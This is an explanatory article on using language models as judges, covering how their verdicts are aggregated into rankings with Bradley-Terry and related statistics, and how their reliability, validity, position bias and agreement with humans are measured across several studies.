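# Language models as judges: how reliable their rankings are and what preferences they hide

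## What it means to use a language model as a judge

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. An LLM acts as a judge when someone gives it a criterion and something to evaluate, and treats its output as a verdict. It may evaluate a summary, a chatbot's answer or a piece of code, or choose the better of two answers. Some judges are general-purpose models that follow a written instruction (a prompt), while others have had extra training on examples of good verdicts. The practice, which researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge", has become a standard way to evaluate AI systems, and people now also apply it to things other than texts, such as newspapers, scientific journals and online shops.

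### Why judges came into use

Text generators produce far more than people can read, and paying qualified people to read it is slow and expensive. Counting words was the cheaper substitute. BLEU, a metric for machine translation, and ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, score a machine's text higher the more words and phrases it shares with a reference text. This takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't account for meaning. If the reference is "The concert ended early because of rain", the accurate summary "A downpour cut their show short" shares no words with it, while the false summary "The concert ended early because of riots" shares six of seven.

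Counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer makes little sense for open-ended questions, where very different answers can all be good. In their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note that later metrics built on small neural networks still had trouble measuring qualities such as helpfulness.

The best-known early demonstration that an LLM could do better is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and had LLM judges and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, pick the better of two answers. The strongest LLM judge was GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since overtaken. On the first part of the questions, counting only cases where both sides named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the experts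 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

The 85% agreement rate excludes ties, and Zheng and colleagues counted a case as a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict after the two answers were swapped. With ties included, agreement falls to 66%, compared with 63% between humans and 33% for random verdicts. So GPT-4 agreed with the graduate students who served as judges about as often as another graduate student would have, but the students often disagreed with each other.

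### A definition, and one verdict from start to finish

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) organises the field around the question of how to build reliable LLM-as-a-judge systems.

$$E \leftarrow P_{\mathrm{LLM}}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the text, image or video being evaluated. $C$ is the context, normally a prompt template containing the instruction and the criterion, sometimes with an earlier conversation. The operator $\oplus$ combines the two, and a template can put $x$ at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. $P_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ is the model, treated as a function that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), given the text so far. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. $E$ is the resulting evaluation, which can be a number, a choice, a label or a sentence.

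This covers bad judges as well as good ones, so Gu and colleagues add another formula, $R \leftarrow f_R(P_{\mathrm{LLM}}, x, C)$. Here $f_R$ stands for all the checks and corrections that people build around the judge, and $R$ for an evaluation that is consistent, robust and in line with human judgment. The formula can't be used to calculate $R$, but it identifies where problems can arise: the model, the input and the wording around the input.

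For example, let $x$ be a news article about the rained-off concert plus two summaries of the article, numbered 0 and 1. $C$ is a template that Gu and colleagues reprint from earlier work. It has the model pick the better summary by answering "Summary 0" or "Summary 1" without giving a reason. A program pastes the article and summaries into the template and sends the text to the model. Suppose the model gives nearly all the probability to the word "Summary", and then 70% to "1" and 30% to "0". At temperature 0, which always selects the most likely token, the output is "Summary 1".

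The last step is to turn the model's output into a verdict that a computer can count. Usually a program searches for a fixed phrase, which can fail without an error message. A rule written for "Response 1 is better" will miss "The better one is response 1", though both mean the same. Worse, a rule that takes the first number will record the wrong winner for "Summary 0 reads well, but Summary 1 has the facts right". Developers can require the model to end with a fixed sentence, or use constrained decoding, which blocks every token that does not fit a set format. Constrained decoding guarantees a readable verdict but can distort the probabilities behind it. Developers can also ignore the words and read the probabilities directly, so that a 70% probability becomes a score of 0.7. They do this mostly with yes/no questions.

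### Formats

The same model can deliver its verdict in several forms.

| Format | Example of a question | Example of a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Score | How accurate is this summary, from 1 to 5? | 4 |
| Yes/no | Does the article support this sentence? | No |
| Pairwise comparison | Which summary is better, 0 or 1? | Summary 1 |
| Multiple choice | Which of these five facts can a reader infer from the summary? | Facts 1, 2 and 5 |
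| Ranked list | What is the order of these four summaries, best to worst? | 3, 1, 4, 2 |

Gu and colleagues describe all of these except the ranked list as basic prompt designs. Li and colleagues include the ranked list among their output types. Researchers also use the term "pointwise scoring" for judging one item at a time and "listwise judging" for judging more than two together.

Scoring requires fewer judgments than pairwise comparison, but it can miss small differences, and Zheng and colleagues expected scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changed. Pairwise comparison picks up finer distinctions, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten items to 1,770 for sixty. Some pairwise prompts force a winner, some allow a tie, and some separate "both good" from "both bad". When two items are equal, a forced choice reveals any slight leaning the model has,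 while a tie option may hide it.

### Where the verdicts go

The most visible use of a judge is the leaderboard, which ranks models by the average mark the judge gives their answers to the same questions. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 mark answers this way, out of ten. Training a small model on about 3,000 good conversations raised its average mark from 2.74 to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that the model had quickly picked up a style that GPT-4 (and, roughly, people) liked. The mark is therefore more useful to a buyer who wants a pleasant assistant than to one who wants correct facts.

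Developers also use judges' verdicts to train models. A judge picks the better of two answers, at a scale that human labellers could not match, and developers then train a model to produce answers like the winners. They use judges to label and filter other data too. A quirk in the judge can therefore pass to the next model as well as distort a ranking. Gu and colleagues warn that this process may amplify the judge's existing biases.

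Language models also act as judges inside agents, which are LLM systems that take actions on a user's behalf. A judge inside an agent may choose between candidate plans or tools. Often the agent's whole task amounts to a judgment, such as which search results to show, which news story to put first, or which seller to buy from. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) points out that news sites, shops and search engines already place such agents between their users and their databases. In these cases the user sees the item the agent chose, but nobody sees a score.

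### Reliable is not the same as valid

Reliability, in the narrow sense, is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when nothing relevant has changed. Validity is how well the verdict reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take the distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random errors reduce reliability and systematic errors reduce validity. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for people who use LLM judges, similarly treats a measurement as valid when one can reasonably interpret its scores as being about the concept in question.

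*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly consistent but useless for measuring temperature.

Chen and colleagues then tested seven LLM judges for a similar fault, asking them whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits to the claims changed only wording, length or layout, and should not have affected the verdict. Others changed the claim itself, for instance by saying that a method may work in all river basins rather than in this one, and human annotators had decided which way the verdict should move. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The 94.5% is partly a result of the design, because Chen and colleagues collected graded scores and compared the judges at cut-offs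 that kept stability at 90% or above. A looser cut-off would make the judges more sensitive but less stable. The test also covers only one, fairly specialised criterion. Even so, judges at this setting missed about two-thirds of the real changes, and a test of consistency alone would not have revealed this.

Many writers call a judge "reliable" to mean both that its verdicts are consistent and that they are valid. Gu and colleagues include agreement with humans in the term, and *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists "judgment validity" as one of four components of reliability. Using the word only for consistency is more useful, because fixing one problem may not fix the other. If a judge has a fixed preference for long answers, taking the majority of five verdicts makes it favor them more consistently.

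Researchers usually test a judge's validity by comparing its ratings with people's, which only works if the human ratings are sound. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that human ratings are always sound or that researchers use them consistently. In SummEval, a popular set of rated summaries, people saw five summaries together and rated their fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies compared LLM judges with those ratings but had the judges use other scales, such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One study described the bottom of the scale as "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. These differences make it hard to interpret agreement between the judges' scores and the human ratings.

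### Judging texts and judging names

In the concert example, the judge has something to read, and anyone who doubts its verdict can read it too. Khan and colleagues instead gave twelve LLMs a prompt that names two media outlets, without including any articles, and asks the model to rank them by their journalistic standards using its "existing knowledge and experience". Here $x$ contains only the two names, so any basis for ranking one above the other has to come from $P_{\mathrm{LLM}}$, that is, from what the model learned in training. That could be the outlets' own reporting, what other people wrote about them, or just how famous they are, and we can't tell which from the verdict.

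Often the questions put to a language model judge have no agreed right answer. A careful reader can establish from an article whether rain or riots ended a concert, but whether one newspaper has higher standards than another depends on what counts as a standard (few errors, prompt corrections, a clear line between news and opinion) and on who does the weighing. Some questions about entities, meaning named things that can be ranked, are easier. A model's answer about which of two journals has the higher citation index can be checked against the record and found wrong, but no record settles which journal publishes better papers.

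Researchers can still measure reliability for such questions by asking again, swapping the names, and checking whether the order stays the same. Validity is harder to measure because there is no standard to compare the rankings against. Khan and colleagues therefore describe the preferences they find without calling them desirable or undesirable.

The survey by Gu and colleagues does not discuss judging things by name alone, though its informal definition allows for it. The definition covers the evaluation of "objects, actions, or decisions", and a newspaper is presumably an object. But the prompt designs in the survey supply the material to be judged, and the twelve benchmarks it lists for testing judges ask for comparisons or scores of responses. The applications it covers include ranking documents, checking clinical notes and finding relevant facts in legal cases. Credit scoring and rating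 companies on environmental and social criteria come closer to judging by name, but there too Gu and colleagues see the strength of LLMs in analysing texts such as financial news and reports. Their list of biases has one entry on the effect of a name, which is that judges may give a higher mark to an answer labelled "gpt-4", but even those judges have an answer to read. Evidence that LLM judges agree with people about texts is therefore little help in deciding how far to trust a ranking of names.

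Khan and colleagues cite the survey when they write that explicitly asking models to rank entities "parallels LLM-as-a-judge evaluations". They add that explicit choices "do not provide a complete picture" of the preferences that may affect which news articles, research papers or products a model selects for someone.

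## How single verdicts become a ranking

When a judge compares items two at a time, someone still has to combine its verdicts into a ranking. Suppose four models, A to D, each summarise the same ten news articles, and a judge picks the better summary for every pair of models on every article. There are six pairs of models, so the judge gives sixty verdicts. Each row below shows one model's wins.

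| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total | Preference percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 7 | 9 | 22 of 30 | 73 |
| B | 4 | – | 6 | 8 | 18 of 30 | 60 |
| C | 3 | 4 | – | 7 | 14 of 30 | 47 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | 6 of 30 | 20 |

The preference percentage is the number of comparisons an item won divided by the number it took part in. With $w_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ beat $j$, it is

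$$P(i)=\frac{\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij}}{\sum_{j\neq i}(w_{ij}+w_{ji})}$$

Sorting by this number gives the order ABCD. Khan and colleagues rank news outlets, journals and shops in the same way. They keep to this simple method because every source in their tests meets every other source equally often, so no source gains from having easy opponents. Butler and Whelan (2000) point out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that the standard statistical model would produce the same order on such a balanced schedule. The percentage does depend on which competitors are included, though. Without D, A's figure drops from 73 to 65, even though its results against B and C are unchanged.

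### Items that face different opponents

Now suppose the budget covers only comparisons of A with B, B with C, and C with D, and the results of those pairings are the same as above. A wins 60% of its comparisons, C 55%, B 50% and D 30%. C now ranks above B, although B beat C 6–4, because half of C's comparisons were against D, the weakest model, while half of B's were against A, the strongest.

The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. It gives each item a strength $\pi$ and assumes that the probability of $i$ beating $j$ is

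$$p_{ij}=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

Ernst Zermelo published the idea in 1928 for chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so we can set D's strength to 1. C beat D 7–3, which makes C's strength 2.33. B beat C 6–4, so B's is 1.5 times as large, or 3.5, and by the same reasoning A's is 5.25. The order is ABCD again. The model also predicts that A would beat D 84% of the time, for a pair the judge never saw. (In the full table A won 90%.)

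With more results than this, the strengths can't match every pair exactly, so software looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. With those strengths, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. For the full table, the strengths are about 6.6 for A, 4.1 for B, 2.6 for C and 1 for D. These give A a 62% chance of beating B, 72% for C and 87% for D. Over ten comparisons with each, that adds up to A's 22 wins.

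Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of the strength, $\beta=\ln\pi$, and call it the rating. An average item then has a rating of 0, and only the difference between two ratings affects the prediction. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that odds multiply. If the odds are 1.5 to 1 that A beats B, and 1.5 to 1 that B beats C, then the odds that A beats C must be 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this assumption to a 1955 paper by I. J. Good. The judge in the example chose A over C 70% of the time, so the assumption fits closely here.

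The calculation can fail when data are sparse. Butler and Whelan give an example with four teams, where a and b have each won one game against the other, as have c and d, and a has beaten c once. The model then gives b a 100% chance of beating d because of a single game that neither of them played in. A common remedy is a small penalty that pulls extreme ratings towards the middle.

### Ties

Some judges may declare a tie. The simplest treatment is to count it as half a win for each side, which Butler and Whelan consider workable if the aim is only to estimate strengths. Roger Davidson's extension of 1970 gives ties a probability of their own:

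$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j+t},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{t}{\pi_i+\pi_j+t},\qquad t=\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}$$

The tie parameter $\nu$ describes how readily the judge declares ties. Ties are most likely between equally strong items. The formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model among the verdicts that aren't ties.

An item with a rating of $\ln 4$ has a strength of 4, and an average item, with a rating of 0, has a strength of 1. If the two are compared with $\nu=1$, the term for ties is $t=\sqrt{4\times 1}=2$ and the denominator is $4+1+2=7$. The stronger item wins with probability 4/7, loses with probability 1/7 and ties with probability 2/7. Its expected selection difference, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, is 3/7, or about 43 percentage points. If ties weren't allowed, it would be 3/5.

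Song, Park and colleagues (2026) use this difference in *Source Preference in the Wild* to measure how strongly a shopping or search agent favours a source. They need the model because sources in real search results appear alongside very different mixes of rivals.

### Comparing two rankings

The three-pairing schedule produced the order ACBD by simple percentages and ABCD by Bradley–Terry. Kendall's tau measures how far two such rankings agree:

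$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four items make six pairs. The two rankings put five of these pairs in the same order and reverse only B and C, so $\tau=(5-1)/6=0.67$. A $\tau$ of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and unrelated rankings average 0.

A given value of Kendall's tau is more impressive for a longer list. Four of the 24 possible orders of four items score 0.67 or higher against ABCD, so a random shuffle would do that well one time in six. With sixty items, reaching 0.67 by chance is practically impossible. Tau also treats all pairs alike, so swapping first and second place lowers it as much as swapping the last two.

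### Verdicts that go round in a circle

A judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. These verdicts are non-transitive, so no ranking can match all three. This can happen when the judge changes criteria between pairs, for instance if it prefers A to B for accuracy, B to C for completeness, and C to A for brevity.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, ICML 2025) measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions with answers from many models. AlpacaEval normally compares every model with a fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, and ranks the models by how often they beat it. This method needs few comparisons, but it only works if the choice of baseline doesn't affect the ranking.

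The main judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now several generations old. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, twice per order, and Xu and colleagues averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer. The researchers chose four groups of three models, some far apart in quality and some close together. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions produced non-transitive verdicts, and the rate was highest when all three models were close in quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in every group. The published version adds GPT-4o-mini, which had rates of 3.4% to 4.0%.

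Few of these cases are full circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Xu and colleagues treated any averaged preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie and counted every set of three results that doesn't fit a single ordering. Only two of the fourteen such patterns are circles, and even a judge with a perfectly consistent scale can produce some of the other twelve. If it prefers A to B 51.5% of the time and B to C 51.5% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts 53% for A over C, which counts as two ties and a win. Without the band for ties, the rate of inconsistent sets fell below 3% for both main judges in every group.

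Averaged over all the instructions, the results showed no circles among the 20 models, but the win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Such inconsistencies can make a ranking depend on the baseline model. GPT-4-Turbo ranks above GPT-4o when both are compared with Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o leads by 68% to 67% when both are compared with Llama-3-70B.

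Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, which produced 20 rankings. Only four models held the same place in all of them. On average, 61% of models held the same place in any two rankings. Counting exact places is a strict test, since swapping two neighbours moves both models, and a one-point lead on 805 instructions could easily be chance. But published leaderboards show exact places, and readers tend to trust them.

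Their fix is to compare every model with every other in a round-robin, then fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results. They checked it against Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two unnamed chatbots. With the judge's preference for long answers already corrected for, the fix raised Kendall's tau with the human ranking from 0.821 to 0.863. This means that 13 of the 190 pairs among twenty models were in the wrong order, down from 17. The length correction alone had a much larger effect on the original AlpacaEval ranking, reducing the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 35 to 17.

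A round-robin also takes many more pairings than a fixed baseline. Adding one model to a leaderboard of 20 takes 20 pairings instead of one, each over the whole set of instructions. Xu and colleagues therefore propose a tournament called SWIM, which finds the new model's place by choosing each opponent based on the ratings so far. The number of pairings grows only with the logarithm of the leaderboard's length (five for 20 models), and the resulting rankings agreed with the human ranking almost exactly as well as those from the full round-robin did.

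None of this removes the circles, because Bradley–Terry assumes they don't exist. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 6–4, every item has won half its comparisons and the model gives all three the same score. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this assumption but consider it acceptable here because circles were very rare after they averaged the verdicts. They also tried changing the prompt. Adding a checklist of criteria made non-transitive verdicts slightly less common, but asking the judge to reason first or allowing ties made them more common.

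### How certain a place is

In the first example, B beat C 6–4. A judge that picked at random would produce a split of 6–4 or wider about three times in four. B's lead over C may therefore be due to chance, so a ranking needs an estimate of how much chance could have changed it.

Confidence intervals for the ratings usually come from the bootstrap. A program draws verdicts at random from the existing set, putting each back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the ratings to the drawn verdicts and repeats the process hundreds of times. The range containing the middle 95% of an item's ratings is its confidence interval.

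One odd article can affect all six verdicts about it, so they are not independent evidence and the program should draw them together. Song and colleagues therefore redraw whole user requests, with all their comparisons. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), which uses an LLM judge to score a test of visual imagination in text-only models, redraws whole tasks. It also estimates how likely each model is to hold each place, which is easier to read than a set of overlapping intervals.

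Intervals for models' ratings can be turned into intervals for their places in the ranking. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) does this by testing every pair of models, correcting for the number of tests, and counting how many models are significantly better or worse than each one. A model with two significantly better models is third at best, and a model with one significantly worse model is second to last at worst. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same counting to Bradley–Terry ratings.

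In a rough calculation that treats the sixty verdicts as independent, only two differences between the four summarising models are significant, A over D and B over D. These give the following places.

| Model | Place by percentage | Places the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 to 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 to 4 |

With a hundred comparisons per pair and the same percentages, all six differences would be significant and the order ABCD would stand.

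LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, also publishes a ranking that allows for chance. It places a model below only those whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models often share a place. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) searched for the most influential votes and found that removing very few of them can change the top of the ranking, even in the version based on intervals. The bootstrap does not detect this because it redraws votes at random and hardly ever removes exactly those votes.

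The width of the intervals can also help compare judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) has different judges rate the same models and takes a narrower average interval as a sign of a more consistent judge, which measures how reliable the judge is but not whether its ratings are valid.

### What a smooth ranking can hide

Averaging many verdicts turns a judge's slight preference into a consistent ranking. If a judge prefers A to B on 55% of questions, a 500-question test will rank A first about 99 times in 100. The ranking will be just as consistent if the preference comes from the judge's bias as it would be if A's answers were better.

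Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, argue that this happens in Arena-Hard Auto, a popular benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena users. They had four LLM judges use a five-point scale to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and to give an overall verdict. They then checked how well the five marks predicted the overall verdict, because a judge that followed its instructions should have based the verdict on those marks.

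The marks on the five criteria left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts unexplained and 45% of the variation in GPT-3.5-Turbo's. The unexplained share was 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 71% when the model reasoned first and as much as 90% when it didn't. Most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, so a model that did well on style nearly always did well on correctness.

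Arena-Hard Auto then turns the five-point verdicts into wins and losses, gives a strong preference three times the weight of a weak one, and fits a Bradley–Terry model. When Feuer and colleagues repeated their check on the finished ratings, the five criteria now explained 99.8% of the variation. They conclude that the aggregation hides the uncertainty in the verdicts and makes the ranking look more stable than it is.

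The contrast between those figures is partly expected, because single verdicts are noisy and averaging hundreds of them into a rating reduces the noise. When the criteria are so closely correlated, almost any one of them will also predict the overall rating well. The "unexplained" share need not be random either, since the judge may be consistently applying a criterion of its own. Still, a reader who sees only the final ratings can't tell that DeepSeek-R1-32B barely followed its scoring instructions. Bootstrap intervals would not reveal it, because they reuse verdicts from the same judge. Feuer and colleagues, who examined a single benchmark, recommend that designers report the uncertainty along with the ranking and check whether judges follow the criteria.

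More data may not settle the ranking, even when the judge applies a fixed scale. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines when the marks from a judge that scores answers one at a time reveal the true ranking of the models, if the judge's error rates are unknown. With two possible marks, such as right and wrong, the marks reveal the true ranking under mild conditions, chiefly that the judge has the same error rates for every model and gives good answers the higher mark more often than bad ones. With three or more possible marks, they may not reveal it even with unlimited data.

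Suppose a judge gives model X the marks 1, 2 and 3 on 20%, 60% and 20% of questions, and gives model Y the same marks on 30%, 35% and 35%. If the judge is always right, Y is slightly better, with an average of 2.05 against 2.00. But if the judge gives a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 1, the true averages are 1.75 for Y and 1.80 for X, and the order reverses. We can't tell from the marks alone whether the judge made these errors. Vossler and colleagues therefore build the possible errors into the calculation as explicit assumptions and vary those assumptions to see whether the ranking changes. In some of their tests, this raised the share of intervals that contained the true value by 30%.

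## Measuring how reliable a judge is

The order of models X and Y depended on how often the judge gave a 2 to an answer that deserved a 1. To find out how often a real judge makes such errors, researchers compare its verdicts with people's verdicts on the same items, usually using percentage agreement or Cohen's kappa. They also compare the judge's verdicts with its own on another run, usually by measuring repeatability or position consistency.

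### Agreement with people

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. Some of this agreement happens by chance. A judge that picks at random between two answers will agree with a person half the time on average.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

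Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a judge and a person agree on 70% of pairs, and each prefers the first answer half the time. By chance they would both pick the first answer on 25% of pairs and both pick the second on another 25%, so $p_e=0.5$ and $\kappa=(0.70-0.50)/(1-0.50)=0.40$.

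Now suppose a judge and a person each mark 200 summaries as pass or fail. They agree on 75% of them, and each passes 80%. Chance agreement is $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$, so $\kappa=(0.75-0.68)/(1-0.68)=0.22$. Raw agreement is higher than before, but kappa has nearly halved because chance agreement is also higher. The judge fails only 15 of the 40 summaries that the person fails.

| | Person passes | Person fails |
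|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 135 | 25 |
| Judge fails | 25 | 15 |

The judge passed 25 of the 40 summaries that the person failed. A program that passed every summary would agree with the person 80% of the time, more often than this judge does, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the judge. A judge that correctly marks 90% of good summaries and 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the summaries are bad, but only 0.43 if 5% are. Kappas from data sets with very different mixes are therefore hard to compare.

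### Agreement with itself

Repeatability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when it receives the same prompt again. Some researchers report it as a percentage, and others as Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can compare more than two sets of verdicts.

Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same when the two items are swapped. Gu and colleagues write it as

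$$\text{Position consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\left(S_i^{r12}=S_i^{r21}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of pairs. $S_i^{r12}$ is the verdict on pair $i$ when answer $r1$ comes first, and $S_i^{r21}$ is the verdict when $r2$ comes first. Each verdict is recorded as the chosen answer (or a tie), not as its place in the prompt, so a judge that picks $r1$ both times is consistent. The function $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the two verdicts match and 0 otherwise. Other papers report the share of verdicts that change, often called the flip rate.

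Three very crude judges, each choosing between two answers, show how the measures can give different results. People prefer the first answer as often as the second, and they prefer the longer one 60% of the time.

| How the judge decides | Agreement | Kappa | Repeatability | Position consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
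| Always picks the longer answer | 60% | 0.20 | 100% | 100% |

The judge that only looks at length is perfectly consistent on both counts.

### An early comparison of judge models

Gu and colleagues compared ten models on LLMEval², a collection of 2,553 pairs of answers with human preferences, and showed each pair in both orders. The models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Results for eight of the ten are below.

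| Judge model | Agreement with people | Position consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 61.5% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 61.7% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 60.8% | 76.8% |
| o1-mini | 60.2% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.5% | 69.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 54.7% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.7% | 38.9% |

The models differed much more in position consistency than in agreement. Four of the models in the table (o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1) are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They showed no clear improvement over GPT-4-turbo as judges, though Gu and colleagues had expected one.

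Ties account for some of the low agreement. People called about 19% of the pairs a tie, and GPT-4-turbo agreed with them on only 30% of those, compared with 69% of the rest. Leaving out the ties would have raised its overall agreement from 61.5% to 69%.

GPT-4-turbo agreed with people about equally often whether their preferred answer was in one position or the other (68% and 69% of pairs), yet it changed a fifth of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. Those changes must have gone in both directions and roughly cancelled out. Gemini 2.0 Thinking agreed with people on 65% of pairs when their preferred answer was in one position and 78% when it was in the other, so it seems to have favoured one position. Position consistency counts both kinds of change, while a measure of how often each position wins detects only the second.

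The survey also reports six other biases, such as a preference for long answers, but each result is based on only 24 to 34 verdicts. These come from a set of 80 pairs shown in both orders, so each result covers only 12 to 17 different pairs. On the smallest samples, a single verdict changes the result by four percentage points. For example, GPT-4-turbo's 100% and o1-mini's 96% on one of these tests differ by one verdict.

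### Twenty-one judges in 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran a much larger comparison on three benchmarks, with 21 judge models from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with expert preferences. JudgeBench has 350 items in areas such as mathematics and coding, labelled by which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected answer.

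The table shows five of the judges. The last two columns are from MT-Bench.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa (rank) | JudgeBench kappa (rank) | Repeatability (alpha) | Flip rate after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.98 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 (2) | 0.88 (1) | 0.96 | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 (5) | 0.28 (20) | 0.95 | 8% |
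| MiniMax M2.7 | 83% | 0.43 (17) | 0.72 (5) | 0.89 | 18% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81% | 0.41 (18) | 0.29 (19) | 0.99 | 19% |

On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to agreement by chance and recommend reporting kappa as the main figure.

Chance explains only part of the drop on MT-Bench, though. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement there at about a third, because there are three possible verdicts. Correcting Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85% for that would give a kappa of about 0.77, not 0.51. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, since the 85% excludes every pair that people called a tie and the kappa apparently includes them. With chance agreement at one third, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to 67% agreement over all the pairs, very close to the 66%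 that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. About half of the drop therefore comes from including ties, so anyone quoting an agreement rate of 85% should say how ties were handled.

The ranking of the judges also depended heavily on the benchmark. Eleven of the 21 moved by at least four places between benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three benchmarks.

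Some of this movement is noise. Llama 3.3 70B ranks twelve places above MiniMax M2.7 on MT-Bench, but their kappas differ by less than four points. Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures. A rough calculation puts the margin of error on each kappa at about three points either way, so the order in the middle of the MT-Bench ranking means little. On JudgeBench, MiniMax M2.7 leads by 43 points, which is far too much for chance. MT-Bench measures how well a judge matches experts' preferences, while JudgeBench tests whether it can pick the correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B was evidently much better at matching preferences. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one of each kind.

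Of the judges Norman and colleagues ran several times, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with an alpha of 0.99. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges, changing 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench when the answers were swapped. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had an alpha of 0.99, and it changed 12% of its verdicts on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues call this combination of high repeatability and position bias the consistency–bias paradox, although one would expect it of any judge that partly follows a fixed rule about position. They advise checking for position bias whenever repeatability is above 0.95.

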